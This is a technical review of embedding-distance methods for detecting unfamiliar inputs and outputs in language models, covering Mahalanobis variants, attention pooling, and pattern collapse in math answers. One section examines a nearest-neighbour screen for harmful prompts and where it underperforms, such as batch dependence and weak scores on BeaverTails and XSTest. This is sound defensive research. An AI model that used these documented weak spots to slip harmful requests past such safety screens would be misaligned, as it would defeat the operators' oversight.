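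Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, this distance is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at $z$. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks inputs by how improbable their embeddings are under a simple model of the familiar embeddings. Once the mean and matrix are stored, scoring adds very little computation to the language model's normal run.

### Subtracting a background distance

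Probability alone can mislead, as the house-number photographs showed, and comparing it with a background model can help. Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to embeddings. They fitted a second Gaussian to a broad background set and subtracted its distance, $\text{MD}_0$, to get the *relative Mahalanobis distance*:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the background is also centred on the origin, with a variance of 4 in both directions. The background distances are 1 for the point (2, 0) and 0.25 for (0, 1), so the relative distances are 0 and 3.75. A horizontal displacement of 2 is equally ordinary in both sets, so the two distances for (2, 0) cancel. The vertical displacement of (0, 1) is ordinary in the background but rare in the reference set, so subtracting the background distance barely reduces its score.

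Zero isn't a natural boundary for the score, although the paper suggests reading a negative score as relatively familiar and a positive one as unfamiliar. At (2, 0), where the relative distance is exactly 0, the reference Gaussian is four times as dense as the background one because it spreads the same total probability over a smaller area. The two densities are equal only at a relative distance of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. This offset doesn't affect the AUROC, but it means a builder should choose the threshold from data.

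For summarization, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web text, as the background set. They built the output background from the model's own summaries of those documents, so they needed no human-written summaries. The generated summaries may also contain the defects that appear when the model works on unfamiliar material. For translation, they used 100,000 sentence pairs each from the training data and from ParaCrawl, a web collection of English and French text. Replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4 gave very similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend much on the exact background.

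One can also train a classifier on the two labelled groups of embeddings to separate reference from background. The paper used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the dimensions, and took the unnormalized output for "background" as the OOD score. This method is closely related to relative distance. If the reference and background Gaussians had the same covariance matrix, the squared terms in the relative distance would cancel and leave a weighted sum of the dimensions, as in logistic regression.

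### Results on summaries and translations

These are the AUROCs for the BBC summarizer:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
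| Output, plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every method separated the far shifts almost perfectly, so the near shifts are more useful for comparing them. On CNN and DailyMail articles, where perplexity scored 0.424, plain input distance reached 0.651, relative input distance 0.828 and relative output distance 0.958. The classifier did better still, but its scores for other news publishers largely overlapped with those for chats and Reddit stories. Relative distance placed the news articles between the BBC articles and the far shifts, which helps someone who wants to keep summarizing other newspapers and refuse only chat logs.

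The English-French translation model gave less uniform results:

| Test set | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.609 | 0.786 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.733 | 0.858 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.739 | 0.861 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.482 | 0.355 |
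| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.838 | 0.939 |
| IT | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.922 |

Subtracting the background improved detection on every test set except the legal texts, which no score detected. On these texts, relative distance performed well below chance, so legal sentences tended to score as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training distribution. This is consistent with the legal texts' heavy word overlap with the training data.

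Ren and colleagues observe that output scores work better for summarization and input scores for translation. They explain the summarization result by noting that bad summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the human-written ones in the reference set. A translation has to follow its source closely, so its embedding may add little to what the input embedding already contains. But the tables only partly support this pattern. In translation, the input's advantage with relative distance is never more than 0.034, and with plain distance the output did better on eight of the nine test sets. In summarization, the classifier separated CNN articles slightly better from the input than from the output. Input distance is also more practical because the system can compute it before generating anything.

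*AP-OOD* repeated both experiments. On the CNN and DailyMail articles, most of the summarization results were similar to the original ones. Relative distance scored 0.814 for inputs and 0.934 for outputs, and the classifier scored 0.995 and 0.985. However, plain output distance scored 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the original experiment. The cause is unclear. The repeat used 100,000 reference examples instead of 10,000, and its description suggests that the reference embeddings came from generated summaries, not human-written ones. If so, any stock phrases the model also produces for BBC articles would count as familiar.

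The translation results changed more, which weakens the case against perplexity. In Ren's experiment, perplexity ranked IT texts and subtitles in reverse. In the repeat, it reached 0.913 on both, and its average over eight test sets was 0.723, slightly above the 0.715 for plain output distance. *AP-OOD* attributes perplexity's strong results to the low ambiguity of translation, but that can't explain the difference between the experiments, since both used the same task. One difference is that the model in the repeat was trained for only 100,000 steps, against two million in the original. Whatever the reason, two models with the same architecture and training data gave opposite rankings, so a builder can't assume that a published ranking of detectors will hold for a newly trained model.

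### Too few examples for the covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if the reference set is too small. Three points lie in a plane, and more generally, $n$ examples vary in at most $n - 1$ directions. In every other direction the variance is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 have 4,096 dimensions, so the 360 arithmetic problems on which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it would leave at least 3,737 directions with no variance. The summarizer's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, and *AP-OOD* could evaluate relative distance only with 1,024 or more background examples.

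With slightly more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but isn't necessarily accurate. The estimated covariance matrix tends to understate the smallest variances, which inflates the distance because it divides by them. If the embeddings are Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, a new familiar example has an average distance of 1,024 under the true covariance matrix. The average is about twice as large with a matrix estimated from 2,048 examples, and about 11% too large with one estimated from 10,000. The examples used for fitting don't show this inflation, so a threshold based on their distances would flag too many new familiar inputs. The threshold should come from examples not used for fitting.

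One common repair is *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. The simplest form adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = \Sigma + \lambda I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Barkley and colleagues use this form with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Another fix is the *pseudo-inverse*, which inverts the matrix only in directions where the reference set varies and ignores the other directions.

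The two repairs can give opposite answers. Suppose all the reference points lie on a horizontal line, with a variance of 1 along it, and a new point is 0.1 directly above the mean. Its distance is $0.01/0.0001 = 100$ with $\lambda = 0.0001$, but 0 with the pseudo-inverse. Shrinkage with a very small constant gives heavy weight to any movement in a previously unused direction, while the pseudo-inverse gives it none. When the reference set has fewer examples than dimensions, this choice may matter more than the choice between plain and relative distance, but a paper that reports only "Mahalanobis distance" doesn't specify which repair it used.

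### One Gaussian for several clusters

In their paper on Rainproof, Darrin and colleagues object that a single Gaussian has one peak, while familiar data may form several groups. Detectors for classifiers usually fit a separate mean for each class and measure the distance to the nearest one. Generated text has no such classes, and Darrin and colleagues found that its embeddings do not form a single cluster.

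The problem appears in a one-dimensional reference set with half its examples around $-5$ and half around $5$, each half having a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A new example at 5, in the middle of a familiar group, has a distance of $25/26 \approx 0.96$. A new example at 0, where there are no reference examples, has a distance of 0 and is scored as the most familiar input possible. A company whose assistant handles both tax questions and holiday bookings could have this problem with a request whose embedding lies between the two groups.

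Measuring the distance to the nearest reference examples avoids the Gaussian's assumption of a single peak. In *AP-OOD*'s summarization tests, nearest-neighbour distance raised the average AUROC for outputs from 0.860 to 0.885 but lowered it for inputs from 0.884 to 0.804. It should have helped in both cases if clustering were the Gaussian's main problem. Ignoring clusters is a real flaw in the theory, but on these data it was apparently not the main reason the Gaussian missed articles.

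### What averaging discards

The final objection is that different sets of token embeddings can have the same average. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with two-token texts with two-dimensional embeddings. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

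The remedy in the paper is *attention pooling*, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state of token $t$ and $q$ a vector that the detector learns from familiar examples. Each token's weight is

$$a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta\, q^\top h_s}}$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the same direction as $q$. The method takes the weighted sum of the tokens' values $q^\top h_t$ and compares it with the same sum over all the tokens in the reference set, pooled together. The squared difference is the distance for one vector $q$. The full score adds up the distances for many such vectors, with a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

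With $q = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$ in the example, the tokens of a familiar text have values of 2 and −2 and weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted sum is 1.93. The pooled reference set gives the same sum, so the distance is 0. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens have a value of 0, so the sum is 0 and the distance is $1.93^2 \approx 3.7$. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens get equal weight, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance if it has as many vectors as dimensions. Training adjusts the vectors so that familiar texts get small distances, while a penalty keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance small.

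On the BBC summarizer, attention pooling improved on plain distance most where the shift was near:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, plain distance | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Input, attention pooling | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output, plain distance | 0.627 | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| Output, attention pooling | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

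The table omits forum threads because the publishers of that dataset have retracted it. *AP-OOD* also reports FPR95 with ID as the positive class, which makes it the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted. Averaged over the four test sets, this share was 39.7% with plain input distance and 4.7% with the paper's method. The best competing method, which trains a small network to map familiar embeddings into a tight sphere, reached 27.8%. The gain was much smaller in translation, where the best average AUROC was 0.774 and the detector still accepted 70% of unfamiliar inputs.

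Two details weaken the claim that averaging was the main problem. First, the paper chose $\beta$ and the number of vectors by testing how well each configuration separated BBC articles from C4 documents, so even the version described as unsupervised benefited from background text, which plain distance does not use. Second, when every method could train on 10,000 C4 examples, logistic regression on ordinary averages reached 0.995 on CNN and DailyMail inputs, against 0.999 for attention pooling. The averages therefore contained enough information to tell CNN from the BBC, but the plain Gaussian gave too little weight to the directions that separated them.

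For summarization, a builder with some background text can get most of the benefit from a simple classifier. On Reddit stories and chats, every method except relative distance was nearly perfect with as few as eight background examples. Attention pooling helped more in translation, where it averaged 0.883 on inputs when trained with background text, compared with 0.847 for logistic regression and 0.792 for relative distance.

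### Distance in larger pretrained models

These summarization and translation models were small by current standards. Barkley and colleagues (2026) asked whether better pretrained models make the choice of detector less important. They tested 59 model-task combinations without fine-tuning the models or using class labels, and compared a single Gaussian with their own more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, on each.

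ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the reference embeddings. From it the detector estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the log-density of familiar embeddings at $z$, and computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\text{Tr}(\nabla s(z))}$$

The denominator measures how sharply the log-density curves around $z$. The detector flags embeddings whose $T$ is unusually high or low compared with the reference examples.

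For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $T$ is $\lVert z \rVert^2/d$, which is close to 1 for nearly all samples. In 1,024 dimensions, familiar examples have Mahalanobis distances of about 1,024, usually give or take about 45, and practically none lie near the centre. An embedding exactly at the mean would therefore be extremely unusual, and ReSCOPED would flag it, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the score that marks an input as most familiar.

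Only eight of the 59 combinations involve language. They test four models, BERT (a text encoder from 2018) and three sizes of the Qwen3 language model, on two tasks. In CLINC150, the familiar inputs are requests that an assistant supports, and the unfamiliar ones are requests outside its scope. In SST, the familiar inputs are film reviews, and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections of text.

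| Model | CLINC150, Gaussian | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Gaussian | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The gap between the detectors nearly disappears in the largest model. The same happens on a harder image test, where the average gap fell from 0.093 to 0.005 as the model grew. But for the Gaussian, the claim that larger models also improve detection holds only on CLINC150. On SST, old BERT embeddings did better than those of any Qwen3 model. The most useful result for a builder is probably that the plain Gaussian matched or beat the elaborate detector on seven of the eight language combinations.

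None of the tests used generated outputs, so they leave open whether output distance improves with scale. They do show that input distance can be used to screen prompts before generation. Even ReSCOPED added only about 5.4 milliseconds per request on a consumer graphics card, because the system has to compute the prompt's hidden states anyway.

### Nearest neighbours among safe texts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) uses distance to screen for harmful prompts. It flags a prompt as potentially harmful if it is unlike a reference set of about 40,000 ordinary prompts. The embeddings come from three separate text encoders instead of the model that answers, so the method works without access to that model's hidden states. However, it measures how unusual a text is in general, not how unusual it is for that model.

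The method first scales every embedding to length 1. It then draws a ball around each text, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbours, and computes four numbers for each new text:

- *Precision* is 1 if the new text lies inside the ball of any reference text, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* counts how many reference balls contain the new text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
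- *Recall* is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's own ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Three encoders give twelve numbers per text. A standard density model or a one-class classifier then combines each text's numbers into one score, after being fitted only to the numbers for safe texts.

The one-class classifier reached an AUROC of 0.963 to 0.994 on six collections of toxic and hateful text, while plain Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from one of the encoders reached only 0.623 to 0.726. Relative Mahalanobis distance also scored poorly in the paper, but that version fitted both its reference and background Gaussians to the same safe texts. Ren and colleagues' method needs a broad background to work, so these scores are not evidence against it.

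The large advantage over plain distance depends partly on which texts are tested together. The ball around a new text, which determines recall and coverage, extends to its nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. If a batch contains a thousand similar insults, each insult's neighbours are other insults, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference text. The same insult in a batch of ordinary requests would have a much larger ball with many reference texts inside. A live service receives mostly ordinary requests, so the method could perform much worse there than on the benchmark.

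In the paper's ablation, removing these two measures raised FPR95 on four benchmarks from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The remaining two, precision and density, don't depend on the rest of the batch. With only those, the nearest-neighbour approach still had an AUROC of 0.949 to 0.967, far above that of plain Mahalanobis distance.

It is also unclear what these FPR95 figures measure. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. The figures therefore seem to give the share of harmful prompts accepted when 95% of safe ones pass, not the rate of false alarms.

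Scaling embeddings to length 1 has also been used to improve Mahalanobis distance itself. Scaling turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so a difference in length alone no longer counts as distance. Müller and Hein (2025) proposed this kind of normalization in *Mahalanobis++*, according to *AP-OOD*. Barkley and colleagues place that work among methods that rely on class labels, which generated text lacks, so any benefit on generated text needs to be tested separately. In *Trust The Typical*, plain Mahalanobis distance did poorly on normalized embeddings, which suggests that normalization isn't enough by itself.

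The choice of reference set may explain more. In a separate comparison with 10,000 safe texts from one source, the instruction collection Alpaca, plain Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.944. The benchmark's reference set mixes several sources, and one Gaussian may fit the mixture poorly. The paper's appendix also lists Anthropic's hh-rlhf dialogues among those sources, although Ganguly and colleagues note that the supposedly safe half of that dataset contains a lot of toxic text.

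The method was less consistent on prompts that seek harmful help. The one-class version reached 0.958 on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but only 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest. No method did much better than chance when the preferred replies in hh-rlhf served as the familiar data and the rejected replies as the unfamiliar data, because the two replies often differ by only a few words. By contrast, nearly all methods separated mathematics from philosophy, literature and cooking, often almost perfectly. The familiar texts in that test were whole problems with their solutions, which share little vocabulary with a recipe.

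## Why short symbolic answers weaken output distance

A translation or a summary carries over much of the content of its source. A news story about California's water supply becomes a Chinese text about California's water supply, so the embedding of the output still reflects the kind of input. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. Wang and colleagues give four examples from MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted by domain: an algebra question about an inverse function, a geometry question about two chords of a circle, a number-theory question about divisors, and the precalculus task of simplifying

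$$\frac{1}{1-\tan^2 x} + \frac{1}{1-\cot^2 x}$$

The answer to all four is 1.

*Output-space density* is the degree to which the outputs for different kinds of input crowd together in embedding space. Wang and colleagues call the extreme case, where outputs from different domains overlap almost completely, *pattern collapse*. They attribute this to two causes. First, unrelated problems can have the same answer, as $1 + 3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ both equal 4. Second, different answers consist of the same few tokens. In their example, the tokenizer splits 2822 into "2", "8", "2", "2" and 8122/8 into "8", "1", "2", "2", "/", "8". Averaging the token vectors then obscures their order. If every digit had one fixed vector, 1299 and 9912 would have the same embedding. In practice the match is less exact, because hidden states depend on position and context.

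### What overlap does to a distance score

Suppose a share $q$ of the OOD outputs follows the same distribution as the ID outputs, and a score ranks every other OOD output above all the ID ones. The overlapping outputs win half of their comparisons with ID outputs and the rest win all of them, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{q}{2} + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.9$, the AUROC is 0.55, although the score makes no mistakes outside the overlap. FPR95 looks even worse, at about 94%. To catch 95 of every 100 OOD outputs, the detector must flag at least 85 of the 90 that overlap, and a threshold low enough to do that flags the same share of ID outputs. Relative distance and nearest neighbours can't remove this limit, because they use the same embeddings. With complete overlap, any score based on the output embedding alone has an AUROC of 0.5.

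Overlap alone should therefore reduce detection to chance, an AUROC of 0.5, without reversing the rankings. On the near-shift mathematics sets, output distance computed from Llama2's own hidden states had an average AUROC below 0.5, so something besides overlap must have affected the rankings.

### Counting tokens

To show that mathematical answers are unusually dense, Wang and colleagues counted the tokens in the outputs of several tasks with Llama2's tokenizer. If the outputs contain $N$ tokens in total and $N_T$ different types of token, the repetition rate is

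$$D = 1 - \frac{N_T}{N}$$

| Outputs | Tokens | Token types | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy arithmetic | 16,136 | 14 | 99.9% |
| Hard arithmetic | 5,663 | 16 | 99.7% |
| Algebra | 5,234 | 107 | 98.0% |
| Geometry | 2,615 | 75 | 97.1% |
| Translation | 2,500 | 1,065 | 57.4% |
| Translation | 5,000 | 1,832 | 63.3% |
| Translation | 10,000 | 2,980 | 70.2% |
| Summarization | 5,000 | 1,970 | 60.6% |

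In samples of about 5,000 tokens, each distinct token appears on average 49 times in the algebra answers but fewer than three times in the translations. The easy arithmetic answers use only 14 distinct tokens, not many more than the ten digits.

The repetition rate depends on how much text one counts. New types become rarer as a sample grows, and Llama2's vocabulary has only 32,000 types, so the rate approaches 100% for any kind of text. In translation it rises from 57.4% to 70.2% as the sample grows from 2,500 to 10,000 tokens. A sample of 3.2 million tokens would have a rate of at least 99% even if it used the entire vocabulary. The 99.9% for easy arithmetic comes from the largest sample in the table, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures. But the main contrast remains when the samples are similar in size. Geometry answers use 75 types in 2,615 tokens, while translations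 use 1,065 in 2,500.

A high repetition rate is also only a proxy for crowding in embedding space, because it measures variety within one task, while pattern collapse concerns overlap between domains. A system that answers only "spam" or "genuine" and one that answers only "toxic" or "harmless" both have repetition rates near 100%, but their outputs share no words and are easy to tell apart. Comparing how often each token occurs in answers from different domains would be a better measure, though it would still miss the effect of context on the hidden states.

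### The same answer in different contexts

Wang and colleagues illustrate pattern collapse with a plot of output embeddings in which the mathematical domains overlap and the translation domains form separate clusters. They computed the embeddings with SimCSE, a separate sentence encoder, and reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP. An encoder that receives only the text "1" returns the same vector whatever the question was, so identical answers overlap in the plot even when their questions differ.

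The model that generates the answer, however, computes the hidden state of "1" with the question in its context. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models of this type, different token sequences almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token, assuming ordinary random initialization and a finite number of training steps. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two sequences with the same state. The embedding of a one-token answer is the hidden state of that token, so two different questions with the answer "1" still produce different embeddings.

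Different embeddings can still be too close for a distance score to separate. If the reference outputs have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, a consistent difference of 0.01 between algebra and geometry in that direction has almost no effect on the ranking. Pattern collapse in the generating model can therefore only mean that different embeddings lie close together.

Crowding may occur at the final layer, which Wang and colleagues used for output distance. The model predicts the next token from this layer, so states that lead to the same token need to have something in common. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on simple stories and grouped the final-layer states by the token that came next. With larger models and more training, the states within each group moved closer together relative to the distances between groups. If this holds for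 mathematics, the states that produce "1" should move closer together whether the question concerns chords or divisors. But their largest model had only 205 million parameters, and they didn't compare domains.

More recent work on reasoning models suggests that other layers retain a good deal of context. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided solutions to mathematical problems into passages by function, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and trained simple classifiers to recognize the function. Classifiers using hidden states from Qwen3-8B had an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier that used only the words. Identical tokens had different hidden states depending on the function of the surrounding passage, and the functions were easiest to separate in the middle layers. The study tested steps in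 a solution rather than domains, but its results suggest that the final layer is a poor default for a detector.

### Mathematical questions

Input distance avoids the problem of short answers, but Wang and colleagues argue that embeddings reflect the symbols in a question more than the mathematics. Their example uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The expression "2+3+4=?" had a similarity of 0.83 to the product $x^2 y^3 x^4$ and 0.78 to a long calculation that begins with 234 × 2 + 345 × 4, but only 0.65 to "8-0+9=?", which is the closest to it in difficulty and method. The first two contain the digits 2, 3 and 4, while "8-0+9=?" shares only the plus sign, the equals sign and the question mark with the original. The example doesn't show how common this weakness is, because it compares the original with only three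 hand-picked expressions.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues treated each of five MATH domains in turn as familiar. They fitted a Gaussian to the SimCSE embeddings of half its questions, then measured how well Mahalanobis distance separated the other half from each remaining domain. They repeated the test using the dataset's written-out solutions instead. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC for questions, followed by the AUROC for solutions.

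| Familiar domain | Algebra | Geometry | Counting and probability | Number theory | Precalculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | – | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0.86 / 0.72 | – | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Counting and probability | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.54 | – | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Number theory | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.70 | – | 0.72 / 0.68 |
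| Precalculus | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 | – |

Wang and colleagues describe nearly half of the results for questions as completely random and conclude that embeddings can't distinguish the domains in a mathematical sense. That seems too strong, since only seven of the twenty values are below 0.6 and the average is 0.69. The result also depends heavily on which domain is familiar. Counting problems score 0.88 when geometry is the familiar domain, but geometry problems score 0.45 when counting is. If the embeddings contained no information about the domain, both values would be close to 0.5.

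A likelier explanation is that counting problems are more varied. They may concern cookies, dice or committees, so a new counting problem can lie far from the average of the others, while geometry problems form a tighter cluster within this wide spread. The small reference sets may also distort the results. If the test used the same problem sets as the rest of the paper, half a domain contains between 237 and about 594 questions, while SimCSE's embeddings have at least 768 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, the method used to repair the covariance matrix could change the table considerably.

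Later work on embedding models supports the view that they represent wording better than mathematical content. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 text encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The correct answer was closer to the question in 54% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. SimCSE scored 51% on ordinary whole numbers. Encoders built from large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older ones. On a related task in *Evaluating NLP Embedding Models for Handling Science-Specific Symbolic Expressions in Student Texts* (2025), the best encoder separated correct from incorrect pairs of expressions and text with an AUROC of only 0.73.

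In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 270 pairs of statements that express the same mathematics in the language of two different fields, such as set theory and category theory. The best existing encoder ranked the equivalent statement first only 25% of the time, and a version they trained for this task reached 29%. The statements mostly clustered by the field whose vocabulary they used.

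This is a failure for someone searching the mathematical literature, but it may be an advantage for an OOD detector, because the aim is often to notice that a question comes from another field, and vocabulary is good evidence of that. Input distance should therefore work better when a new domain has its own terms than when it has harder problems in familiar words. Arithmetic word problems are a difficult case, since a two-step problem and a six-step problem may use the same vocabulary.

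### Answers with written-out steps

Chain-of-thought prompting lengthens short answers by asking a model to write out its reasoning first, and the extra text should make outputs from different domains easier to separate. The second numbers in the table above come from a test of this idea on the solutions included with MATH. The average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the questions. Twelve of the twenty values were higher than those for the questions, and eight were lower. With counting and probability as the familiar domain, every value remained between 0.40 and 0.54.

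Wang and colleagues conclude that adding steps doesn't solve the problem, but their experiment isn't enough to establish this. They published no matching table for bare answers, so it isn't clear how much the steps improved on a lone number. The solutions came from the dataset, and a model's own reasoning on an unfamiliar problem may look quite different. SimCSE produced all the embeddings, so the test doesn't measure what the generating model's hidden states contain. The test does show that longer outputs didn't make Mahalanobis distance reliable with this encoder.

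### A check for a new task

A builder can test for crowding before relying on output distance. A simple measure compares the spread of outputs within two domains with the distance between the domains. Wu and Papyan use a variant of this ratio:

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean embeddings of the two domains, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the average squared distances of each domain's outputs from its own mean. If both average squared distances are 1 and the means are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.25. If the means are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 4 and the domains overlap heavily.

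The ratio can be misleading in high dimensions because it adds up the variance in every direction. Suppose two domains have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and their means differ by 6 in one of them. The ratio is about 114, which suggests hopeless crowding, but that one direction separates the domains almost perfectly. The check should therefore also use the detector's own distance. For any group of outputs with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average Mahalanobis distance from a reference set is the sum of two terms, as Saghir notes for a score of the same form:

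$$\text{average MD} = (\nu - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\nu - \mu) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1} C)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean, and the second measures the group's spread. In a one-dimensional example, the reference set has mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar outputs have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The unfamiliar outputs have an average distance of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, while new familiar outputs have an average of 1. The unfamiliar outputs are therefore closer on average, even though their centre is farther from the reference mean. Tightly clustered answers could push an AUROC below 0.5 in this way. This might explain the below-chance results for Llama2, but confirming it would require measuring the spread of Llama2's embeddings.

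In practice, the check could run as follows:

1. Pick a few domains that users might plausibly bring to the system, and generate outputs for each with the model itself. Generate familiar outputs too, and keep some of them out of the reference set.
2. Compute the embeddings at the layer the detector will use, averaging over the same tokens.
3. Calculate the two terms for the held-out familiar outputs and for each other domain. Then compute the AUROC, since two averages don't determine how individual outputs rank.
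4. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell the familiar outputs from each other domain, and test it on new examples.

The classifier helps identify why the distance score fails. If it separates two domains that the distance score does not, as it did with BBC and CNN articles, the embeddings contain the necessary information but the score doesn't capture it. If the classifier also fails, crowding is the more likely cause, and the builder can try another layer or the input embedding.

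### Multiple choice, labels, code and long reasoning

Multiple-choice answers are even more restricted than numbers. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits, and the same letters are used in both physics and geography. Wang and colleagues expected pattern collapse here too, and output distance performed worse than they had hoped on a multiple-choice test of eight school subjects.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined how two small language models choose an answer letter. A simple classifier could predict the winning option's position from middle-layer states just after the last option. The letter could be predicted only from later layers, close to the point where the model writes it. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the states after the last option still indicated the winning option's position but no longer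 predicted the correct letter. They didn't test OOD detection, but their results suggest that a final-layer embedding of the answer mostly reflects the letter. A detector might do better with a middle layer, or with the hidden states at the end of the options.

Classification labels probably have the same weakness, although this is an inference from the other cases. A model fine-tuned to label reviews "positive" or "negative" will tend to give a recipe one of those labels too, so its output will resemble the outputs it was trained on. Input distance is the more natural choice for such a system, but it can still fail if fine-tuning has removed the features that distinguish a recipe from a review.

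It is harder to predict how well output distance works on code. Programs for payroll and for astronomy share brackets, keywords and much of their layout, and these common tokens may dominate the average. But the programs also contain names and comments that reveal the subject, so they should overlap less than numerical answers do. A single Gaussian may also fit code poorly if the embeddings form separate clusters. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, found that a large model's final-layer states during reasoning formed more distinct clusters for programming than for law, science or mathematics. These clusters were all within programming, so the result doesn't show whether familiar and unfamiliar programs would be far apart.

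Long reasoning is now the most important case, because current models often write a long trace before a short answer. *Rotate2Think* (2026) reports that the embeddings of such traces are close to a rotation of the prompt embeddings. A rotation fitted to the data reproduced them with a cosine similarity above 0.96. Rotating every embedding leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged as long as the reference set rotates too:

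$$(Rz - R\mu)^\top (R\Sigma R^\top)^{-1} (Rz - R\mu) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

If the relationship were exact, output distance on traces would rank inputs in the same order as input distance. Long traces would then avoid pattern collapse but have no advantage over checking the prompt. However, the relationship is only approximate, and the high similarity may come partly from a component that all texts share, so the small remaining differences could matter.

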